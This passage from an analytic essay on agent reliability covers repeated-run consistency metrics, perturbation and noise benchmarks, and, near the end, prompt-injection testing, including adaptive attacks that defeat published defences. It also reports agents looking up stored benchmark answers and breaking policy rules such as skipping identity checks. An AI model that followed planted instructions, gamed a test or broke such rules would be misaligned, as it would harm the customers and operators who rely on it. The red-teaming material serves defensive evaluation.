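The overall score can stay steady even when results on individual tasks vary a lot. Across all 59 configurations, 33% of the sets of three attempts contained both a pass and a fail. Yet the overall pass rate had a median standard deviation of only 2 percentage points between attempts, because tasks that went from pass to fail were largely offset by others that went from fail to pass.

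### Easy questions and the reliability floor

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four related prompts. The Google researchers chose prompts on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. The benchmark tests models answering questions rather than agents carrying out tasks.

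The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly and got at least one answer right in every family of related prompts. But their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts, a measure they call family pass^4.

Random errors alone would produce most of that fall. If each of four answers is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be right 88.5% of the time. The same applies to the study's headline measure, the gap between how often a model gets at least one answer in a family right and how often it gets all of them right, which ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A model with a 66% chance of answering each prompt correctly would show a gap of about 80 points even if its errors were independent. The gap helps show what a 97% score means over several questions, but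 it doesn't separate inconsistency from ordinary inaccuracy.

The errors were concentrated in one subject, visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton conducted the broadest study of repeated runs, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Five of the models predate 2025, so their individual results are out of date. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra.

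Each model attempted the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. A GAIA question has a short factual answer, but finding it may require searching the web, doing calculations and reading attached files. The researchers computed twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions, from five clean runs of each task and from the perturbed runs.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
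|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task agree on pass or fail |
| | Trajectory distribution | Whether runs use the same actions in the same proportions |
| | Trajectory sequence | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Fault | Success with tool faults, divided by the clean score |
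| | Environment | Success with altered formats and field names, divided by the clean score |
| | Prompt | Success with reworded instructions, divided by the clean score |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
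| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the worst violation was, when there was one |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

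The runs varied even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so that the model would always pick its most likely next word. Small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the provider's servers are, can still change that choice. The researchers warn that an agent may be less consistent in practice if it needs a higher temperature to perform best.

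### A consistency score that constant failure can earn

For a task with success rate p over its five runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that passes all five runs scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. The overall score is the average across all tasks.

On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7% of runs and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another succeeds in 66.5% of runs and scores 0.69. A company that compared the two on consistency alone would choose the less accurate agent.

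A fault in the test can raise the consistency score in the same way. While revising the study, the Princeton team found that the GAIA harness lacked a component for reading Excel files, so the agents failed every task that included one. An agent that failed all five runs of such a task would have earned full marks for consistency. The team also found that agents could reach stored GAIA answers in their working directory and on public websites. An agent that looked up the answer every time would seem consistent too, so the team closed those routes before the final version.

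Small samples also raise the score. If a task is a true coin flip, its score should be 0, but five flips can't split evenly. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two, so the average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2.

A task that an agent has a 50% chance of passing scores 1/n on average over n runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable. A correction for five runs is to multiply the score by 5, subtract 1 and divide by 4. This changes an average of 0.69 to 0.61, which means that two runs of the same task have the same outcome about 81% of the time.

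The preprint of the study contained a larger error. The researchers meant to divide the variation between runs by the greatest variation possible, but their formula divided it by the variation expected at the task's own success rate. They also used a version of the variance that is slightly larger for small samples. With five runs, the ratio was therefore always 1.25 unless all the runs passed or all failed. The score was one minus this ratio, which came out negative, so the software set it to zero. A task that an agent passed four times out of five scored the same as one it passed three times out of five. Four readers noticed the problem independently, and the published paper uses the corrected formula.

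Even with the correction, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often failed to repeat their successes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. That may be right, but smaller models also have more tasks they fail on every run, and each of those counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers give this second explanation for some models that were more consistent on harder GAIA questions. Reporting consistency separately for tasks that an agent passed at least once would help tell the two explanations apart.

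Resource use also varied. The resource scores on the tracker range from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 21% to 39% of the average cost, time or number of calls.

### The same actions in a different order

Two runs can both pass and still take different routes. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, opens the policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. In a second run, it opens the policy before looking up the order. Both runs contain the same actions, so they match perfectly on trajectory distribution. But turning one sequence into the other requires changing two of the four steps, so their trajectory sequence score is 0.5.

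Under Rabanser and colleagues' definitions, an agent's sequence score can never exceed its distribution score, because any difference in the mix of actions also changes the sequence. They found that agents scored higher on distribution than on sequence, which they call a "what but not when" pattern. All 15 agents on the tracker show this pattern, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.19. Only the size of the gap, not its direction, indicates how much the order of actions varies.

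Changes in the order of an agent's steps may not matter. Opening the policy before the order record is harmless, but issuing a refund before checking the customer's identity is a serious mistake, and both swaps lower the trajectory consistency score by the same amount. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied sequences of steps can be useful, and they suggest leaving this measure out where people want an agent to explore.

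Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, distinguish changes in which actions an agent takes (composition drift) from changes in their order (ordering drift). Unlike simpler comparisons, their method accounts for the way an agent's route varies even when the request stays the same. If the refund agent takes a new route after somebody rewords the request, the rewording may therefore not be the cause.

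Measuring drift requires running both the original and the altered request at least twice. The drift is the average similarity among the original runs, plus the average similarity among the altered runs, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If all three averages are 0.8, the drift is zero and the alteration made no visible difference. If the average between the groups is only 0.5 and the other two are still 0.8, the drift is 0.6. Comparing the proportions of actions gives composition drift, and aligning the sequences step by step gives ordering drift.

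The paper also describes a version that gives more weight to late differences. An agent may reasonably start by exploring in different ways, but if its runs still differ near the end, it may have no settled way to finish the job. The refund agent's late steps are also the ones that move money.

Raj and colleagues tested agents on software repair, data transformation and function calling. They report that high accuracy often hid serious inconsistency, and that trajectory measures were far more sensitive than pass@1. A sensitive measure helps locate where two runs diverge, but it also reacts to harmless changes, so someone still has to read the runs.

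### Tool faults, confidence and broken rules

The other three dimensions of the Princeton study go beyond identical reruns.

#### Robustness

Most models scored nearly as well when tools failed or data formats changed as they did under normal conditions. Results varied more when instructions were reworded, including with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. On Princeton's tracker, prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. The newest models lost little on τ-bench, but several models fell sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions however they are worded, while slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

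The researchers find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than new wordings. This may be because the fault test was mild. It triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so only 10.5% of the faults, or about 2% of all calls, would reach the agent. If the experiments followed that code, the high scores are weak evidence of how agents perform when their tools fail often.

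#### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their success rate. Claude models were the best calibrated, although nearly every model was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

An agent that claims 90% confidence in every refund and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the shop's employees can't use its ratings to decide which refunds to check. That requires discrimination, on which random ratings would score 0.5. The tracker's discrimination scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, has one of the two lowest. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at picking out their failures. The exceptions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, did only modestly better.

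#### Safety

GPT-4o judged safety by checking the trajectories for broken rules. On τ-bench, violations included changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check and giving in to pressure from a customer. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. They give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and subtract the average weight from 1 to get an agent's score. Nine of the 15 agents on the tracker score below 0.5, so their violations were on average worse than medium. The verdicts come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers leave human checks of them to future work.

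### Whether enough capability makes this redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can count on reliability to follow from capability only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They also expect people to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence, but below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same score can fail in different ways, as the shop's two 90% agents did.

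An agent that succeeds in a share a of its runs can't score below (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency. At 97% accuracy the minimum is 0.88, so measuring consistency separately adds little. At 80% it is 0.36, and at 50% it is zero. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of accuracy. That claim is too strong for outcome consistency, but consistency and accuracy can still differ widely in the range where most of their agents fall.

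Agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how consistent their outcomes are and how often they break rules. Two agents on Princeton's tracker succeed in 49.9% and 50.3% of runs, but their outcome consistency is 0.67 and 0.55. Another two succeed in 79.0% and 79.1%, but one breaks a rule on about 6% of tasks and the other on about 3%.

The objection is partly right, because more accurate agents tend to be more consistent and to break fewer rules. The Humanity's First Exam results suggest that it is strongest for easy tasks, where the best models' rate of repeated success is close to what their single-answer accuracy would predict. It is weakest for safety. An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs has the same accuracy whether it sends a slightly unclear message in the remaining 1% or refunds the wrong customer.

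### What identical reruns can't reveal

Running the kettle request five hundred times would give the shop a precise success rate for that request. It would not show whether the agent correctly handles a request made 30 days after delivery, because the kettle in the test always arrived twelve days ago. It also would not show whether a stale policy file or a planted instruction can mislead the agent if the test contains neither. With a fixed number of runs, the shop usually learns more about how the agent handles its customers' requests by running many different tasks a few times each.

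Reruns also repeat any mistake in the answer key, so an agent that shares the mistake will have a high pass^k.

If all five runs take place on one afternoon, they use the same version of the model under similar server loads, and they may all succeed or all fail for a reason that no longer applies a week later. The formulas for pass^k and pass@k treat the runs of a task as independent, so they can't correct for this. Spreading the runs over several days helps, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the whole test at intervals to catch slow decline.

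A rare failure usually won't show up in a few runs. If the agent mishandles the kettle request one time in a hundred, it will pass all five runs 95% of the time.

Resetting the system between runs keeps the runs comparable, but it also hides failures caused by the agent's earlier errors. In a real shop, nobody restores the order system after each customer, so a wrong entry from the morning is still there when the agent opens the same order in the afternoon.

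## Experiments with noise and tool failures

Repeated runs of the kettle request show how much an agent's results vary when nothing around it changes. To measure the effect of noise, the shop has to add noise deliberately and keep everything else the same.

### Matched pairs

These experiments usually use matched pairs of runs. The same agent configuration attempts a task with and without one controlled change, and the same grader marks both runs. If the agent fails only the changed version in many more pairs than it fails only the original, the change probably caused the extra failures.

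A task must still be solvable after a tester changes it, so the tester can add last year's policy file but can't just delete the current one. To study missing information, the tester can let the agent ask for it, have a simulated user supply it, and adjust the grading to allow for the question.

Researchers often report the result as relative degradation, which is the drop from the clean score to the perturbed score, divided by the clean score. A drop from 80% to 60% and a drop from 20% to 15% are both 25% degradation. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, but when the clean score is low, one or two tasks can change the figure a lot.

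### AgentPerturb

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, applied this design to four things an agent reads: the user's message, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversations, and the descriptions of its tools. They altered each in three ways, by removing something, adding something irrelevant or making something incorrect. For the refund agent, the twelve combinations might look like this:

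| What changes | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | No order number | A long story about moving house | A misspelled product name |
| Procedures | No approval rule | Last year's policy beside the current one | Refund listed before the identity check |
| Carried-over context | No delivery date in the notes of an earlier chat | Notes about another customer | Complaint attributed to the wrong item |
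| Tool description | No mention of a field the refund tool requires | A tool that doesn't exist | A misspelled tool name |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose what to change in each task, and a model then wrote the edit by following examples. A separate model rejected any edit that altered more than one target, changed the goal, made success impossible or stopped the task from running. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the ten models tested, and it may cope better with changes it chose itself.

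The "incorrect" changes were milder than the name suggests. The instructions for writing them called for spelling, naming and configuration errors that an agent could recover from, and prohibited changing the value of any number, date or amount. The results therefore provide little evidence of how an agent acts when it reads a wrong price.

Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks each from APEX-Agents, which has professional tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, which has long tasks that involve several software applications. Each model ran in the Codex harness and attempted every clean task and every altered version once, for 25 clean runs and 300 altered runs per benchmark.

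| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Relative fall | Toolathlon, clean → altered | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
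| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. A company choosing by clean score on APEX-Agents would have picked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored highest but lost 41 points when the tasks were altered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started four points lower and lost only 3.7. On Toolathlon, though, the two lost almost the same share of their clean scores, so Flash wasn't consistently more fragile.

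#### How much 25 tasks can show

Each task had only one clean run, so the result of a single run changes the clean score by four points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell by less than that, 3.7 points. If one of its 21 clean passes had failed by chance, its clean score would have been 80.0, slightly below its score on the altered tasks.

Flash's fall is equivalent to more than ten tasks. The 300 altered runs are not independent, however, because twelve of them share each task and are compared with the same clean run. A cautious calculation therefore uses 25 observations, one average fall per task. If the fall was as uneven as possible, with some tasks failing in all twelve altered versions and the rest unaffected, the standard error would be √(0.41 × 0.59 / 25), or about 10 points. The fall on a new set of similar tasks would then plausibly lie between 20 and 60 points, which is a wide range but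 well above zero.

The relative figures for Toolathlon are less reliable. GLM-5.2 has the largest fall in the table, 55.6%, but it passed only four clean tasks. For the same altered score, the fall would have been 41% with three clean passes and about 65% with five. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean score of 34.0 can't come from 25 single pass-or-fail runs, so it must either come from a different number of runs or be wrong.

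The 25 Toolathlon tasks were also the only ones, out of 79, for which the researchers could complete every run within their computing budget, which may have excluded the longest tasks. The finding that these changes lower scores seems reliable, since scores fell in all 20 comparisons, but the ranking of models is much less certain.

#### Which changes did the most damage

Xu and colleagues had separate scores for five of the models on all twelve combinations of target and type. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures did the most damage of the four targets and redundant material did the most of the three types, but several combinations were about equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more harm than anything else. When the agent couldn't finish a task straight away because of a removal, it had to ask the simulated user for the missing item. The Toolathlon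 result therefore depends partly on whether agents ask questions, which is a different skill from ignoring clutter.

More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. The three models with the highest scores on a general capability index (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3) lost less than half as much, on average, as the other seven. But the two DeepSeek models are only one point apart on that index, and their relative drops in score on APEX-Agents differ by a factor of ten.

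Altered tasks also cost more. The researchers measured this for Hunyuan-3-High, a model from Tencent, where some of them work. Its successful runs used 73% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on average, and it achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. The median cost of a success barely changed, because most of the increase came from a few runs that got stuck in loops. A shop could therefore overrun its budget even if nearly every refund cost the usual amount.

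#### Thirty failed runs

To see how noise leads to failure, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean one. In 27, the agent's reasoning never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem and gave up. The agent never attributed the trouble to an altered instruction, context or tool. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

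In one failed task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million, so the answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The altered version of the task removed the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in slides the agent could open. The agent answered 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is just the purchase price. It neither searched the slides for the missing figure nor asked for it.

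This audit covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice bad information and recover. Some of the failures might also have happened without any change. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra failed about 14% of further attempts at tasks it had already passed once. Flash passed seven clean Toolathlon tasks and failed 20 of the 84 altered runs of those tasks (24%). Without repeated clean runs, there is no way to tell how many of those 20 failures the noise caused.

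The audit also leaves most of Flash's fall on APEX-Agents unexplained. A 41-point fall over 300 pairs means that at least 123 altered runs scored lower than their clean counterparts, but the audit included only ten APEX-Agents runs. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so many of the others may have lost marks without counting as failures.

### ReliabilityBench

AgentPerturb changes one thing at a time, but a real customer may word a request oddly while the order system is slow. Gupta proposed measuring such conditions together as a "reliability surface", written R(k, ε, λ). Its value is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs when the wording is altered to strength ε and tools fail at a rate set by λ. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary score with no rewording or faults, and R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance of two successes in a row with moderate rewording and moderate faults. Measuring the combinations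 can reveal that an agent handles each problem alone but not both together.

Gupta's 480 runs per model covered only a small part of this surface. Both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to about 88.8%.

The fault results are less clear. In a separate experiment with 80 runs per condition, the agents succeeded 79 times when the only faults were timeouts, 78 times with partial responses, 77 times with a mixture of faults, and 75 times with rate limits, which are refusals by a service that has received too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the agents succeeded only two fewer times with rate limits than with the mixture.

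Gupta also reports that faults lowered the performance of the two agent designs by 7.5 and 10.0 percentage points. The paper gives the same two figures for the losses from rewording, so one pair may be a copying error. The repetition and rewording results are therefore more useful than the claims about fault tolerance, and the framework is more useful than both.

### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, most of them from 2025, with noise from users and from tools. The researchers based their noise categories on logs of real conversations with agents. User noise included vague requests, contradictory requests and changes of topic, while tool noise included outright failures, incomplete data, wrong data and irrelevant material. They added both kinds of noise to customer-service and everyday-service tasks, but only tool noise to question-answering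 tasks that required a search. Each model attempted each task four times.

Scores fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean tasks. Tool noise usually lowered scores more than user noise did. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 81% of clean runs, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a muddled customer means but can't guess the contents of a database. For example, the refund agent can tell that "the ketle thing" is a kettle, but it can't infer a delivery date.

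The 20.8% comes from noise tuned to be harmful, so it doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary failures in real order systems. The researchers had a language model write the noise and kept adjusting its instructions to do as much damage as possible to one agent, built on OpenAI's o3, while leaving the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model. The tuning doesn't seem to have hurt o3 more than the others, though, since its performance fell less than that of most other models on the customer-service tasks.

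Noise in the middle of a run generally did more damage than noise near the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is still exploring at the start and has few choices left at the end, whereas in the middle it builds on whatever it has just read. They did not test this explanation.

They also conclude that stronger reasoning does not make an agent more robust, because models that reason at length sometimes build elaborate explanations around irrelevant or false material. Their own scores support this only in part. With tool noise on τ²-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 32% of its noise-free score with extended reasoning off and 22% with it on.

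### Signalled and silent errors

These losses seem to conflict with the Princeton study, in which Rabanser and colleagues found that most models did nearly as well with tool faults and altered data formats as without them. This may be because the tests involve different kinds of error. A timeout is a signalled error, meaning that the agent receives an error message and can try again. A stale policy file is a silent error, because it looks like any other file and the agent has no reason to stop.

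The contents of the tests fit this explanation. About 90% of the faults in the Princeton study were explicit ones, such as timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. The study also changed the format of data without changing its meaning, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. AgentPerturb altered what the agent read before or during the task rather than making tools fail, and most of those changes would produce no error message.

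But the studies also used different tasks, harnesses and models, and the published code for the Princeton test suggests that few faults reached the agents. The metric probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Princeton's robustness score is one minus the relative degradation, capped at 1, so the AgentPerturb averages would be 0.78 and 0.74 on that scale. GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 would score between 0.94 and 0.98 on APEX-Agents, close to the ceiling that Rabanser and colleagues found. The choice of model and task can therefore account for much of the apparent conflict, even without any difference in the type of error.

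Comparisons within one study are better evidence because the tasks and harness stay the same. Xu and colleagues altered tool descriptions in several ways for Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description with a misleading one lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool from the list lowered it by 5.3. Their explanation is that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still works and raises no error. However, each figure comes from only 19 altered tasks, so the drops represent net losses of four successes and one success.

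AgentNoiseBench's results are evidence against the silent-error explanation. Outright failures did the most harm of any type of tool noise, even though they are the easiest to notice. Gupta's older results don't support the explanation either, since rate limits did slightly more damage than partial responses.

These findings may differ because the agent can do something about some errors and not others. If the order lookup times out once, the refund agent can call it again. If the lookup is down all afternoon, the error message is just as clear, but the agent can't find out when the kettle arrived. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage from outright failures to this loss of information. With a silent error, the agent may have access to what it needs to fix the problem, such as the current policy file, but never look for it.

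An agent that can't reach the order system will probably leave the customer waiting or pass her to an employee, but one that relies on last year's policy will issue refunds it shouldn't, and the record will look normal. The shop should therefore count wrong refunds separately from unfinished requests.

A direct test of how agents handle explicit and implicit tool failures would run the same agent on the same tasks and change only how the tool fails. An order lookup, for example, would return an error in one version and a plausible but wrong delivery date in the other. In both versions, the agent could get the correct date from the courier. ToolMaze, a 2026 benchmark, is close to this design. Xu and colleagues say it measures how agents replan and recover after both kinds of failure.

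### Software that repairs failed runs

If different errors need different responses, a developer can put software around the agent to choose the response. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested such software, which detects signs of trouble, classifies the likely cause and selects a repair. For example, it retries after a timeout but fetches fresh documents when the evidence is out of date. It also limits the number of repairs and checks the result before accepting it.

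In the main experiment, a fixed program carried out 100 artificial tasks without a live language model. The tools were made to fail at set rates, so every method faced comparable faults. The repair software completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. At the highest fault rates, the repair software completed 97.3% and retrying completed 86.7%. The software kept its advantage when all three methods could make only one repair, so the advantage didn't come merely from trying more often.

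When tools failed silently, returning plausible but wrong answers, the repair software without its final check gave wrong answers that went undetected 17.6% of the time, slightly more often than the simpler methods. With the check on, the figure fell to zero. But the check used the tasks' own success criteria, which a shop would not have for a new customer's request. The shop's checker would have to compare the agent's answer with the policy and order records, and it would sometimes be wrong.

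The gain did not show up with a live model. Suresh Babu and Agrawal let a language model choose the tools and write the answers, and ran each method 30 times with injected faults. All three methods succeeded every time. The repair software may still help, because the test was too small and too easy to show a difference of four points. A method with a true success rate of 94.5% would pass all 30 independent runs about 18% of the time. In a further 60 runs, the repair software succeeded 30 times out of 30 with the final check and 29 out of 30 without it.

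If the refund desk's tool times out, the money may already have been sent, and an automatic retry could send it again. These experiments did not cover that problem. Suresh Babu and Agrawal advise stricter checks for tools whose effects can't be undone, including checks that a repeated call won't repeat the effect. But the simulated tools in their main experiment mostly looked up information or did calculations, so a retry could do little harm.

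## Tests in which someone attacks the agent

An attacker, unlike a timeout or a stale policy file, can keep using whatever works. Suppose the shop tests its agent with 1,000 messages that try to talk it into a forbidden refund, sending each one once, and three succeed. If these were muddled requests sampled from the shop's records, 0.3% would be a fair estimate of how often the agent fails on such requests. For attacks, 0.3% is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker can keep sending the three messages that worked.

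The average also depends on which messages the list's author chose to include. If someone adds 1,000 weak messages to a list of 1,000 and none of the new ones works, the average halves, even though the agent is as easy to fool as before.

Wang and colleagues tuned the noise in AgentNoiseBench to do as much damage as possible, which made it close to an attack test. But the noise only made the agent fail at its own task. An attacker who plants instructions usually wants the agent to do something specific, such as send money, and may be happy for it to complete the customer's request as well.

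### Attack success and task success

Testers therefore need two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task success under attack is the share in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. Suppose the shop runs 200 cases, each with an honest customer request and a planted passage in a document the agent will read. In 6 cases the agent issues the attacker's refund, so the attack success rate is 3%. In 170 it serves the customer properly and ignores the passage, so task success under attack is 85%. In the other 24, the agent does nothing for the attacker but also fails to complete the customer's request.

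An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate is meaningless without a measure of how well the agent performs ordinary tasks. Defences can make an agent less useful. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool's output as an injection. The detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Other defences, such as repeating the user's request after each tool call, improved performance on ordinary tasks.

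One of their most effective defences made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text. An agent asked to summarise emails would pick only the tool for reading them, so an injected order to send one would have no effect. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The refund agent has this problem because it needs the refund tool to do its job. The shop would do better to check the delivery date with ordinary code inside the tool, because no wording can make that code approve a 90-day refund.

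### AgentDojo

AgentDojo was an early attempt to make such tests repeatable. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, so it accounts for 144 of them.

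Code inspects the simulated accounts, inboxes and calendars to check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

The original scores, for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date. Less capable models were often harder to attack, presumably because they failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. Debenedetti and colleagues compared only four phrasings, yet choosing the best one for each case raised the success rate by about 10% over the best single phrasing. When the attack addressed the agent by the wrong model name, its success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.7%.

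Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that other people could add tasks, defences and attacks, and they warned that it's extremely easy to build a defence against any one attack. However, researchers still use its four standard settings for comparison. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four.

A fixed suite of attacks can catch regressions. If the refund agent resisted 620 of 629 known attacks last month and resists only 560 after a prompt change, the new prompt has probably broken something, and the shop can read the runs that changed. A rise from 560 to 620 is weaker evidence of improvement, because whoever changed the agent may have seen the attacks.

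### Attacks made for the target

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an experiment on this difference. It used AgentDojo and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks, then tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they had not been designed for them.

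The model is old, but the comparison still matters because both tests used the same model and only the attacks differed. CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's test cases before running the experiment.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

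The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes attack texts, scores how well each one works against the defended model, and uses the promising ones to propose more. More than 500 people joined an online competition to do the same by hand. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all.

| Defence | Rate with fixed attacks | Rate with adaptive attacks |
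|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

All of these figures come from AgentDojo's tasks. MetaSecAlign's low score shows how a fixed set of tests can mislead. Its developers trained it on examples of attacks, and it handled AgentDojo's standard attacks well, but the training gave it almost no protection against new ones.

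Attackers also did better when they knew how the defence worked. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when developed without any information about MELON and 95% of the time when developed with full knowledge of it.

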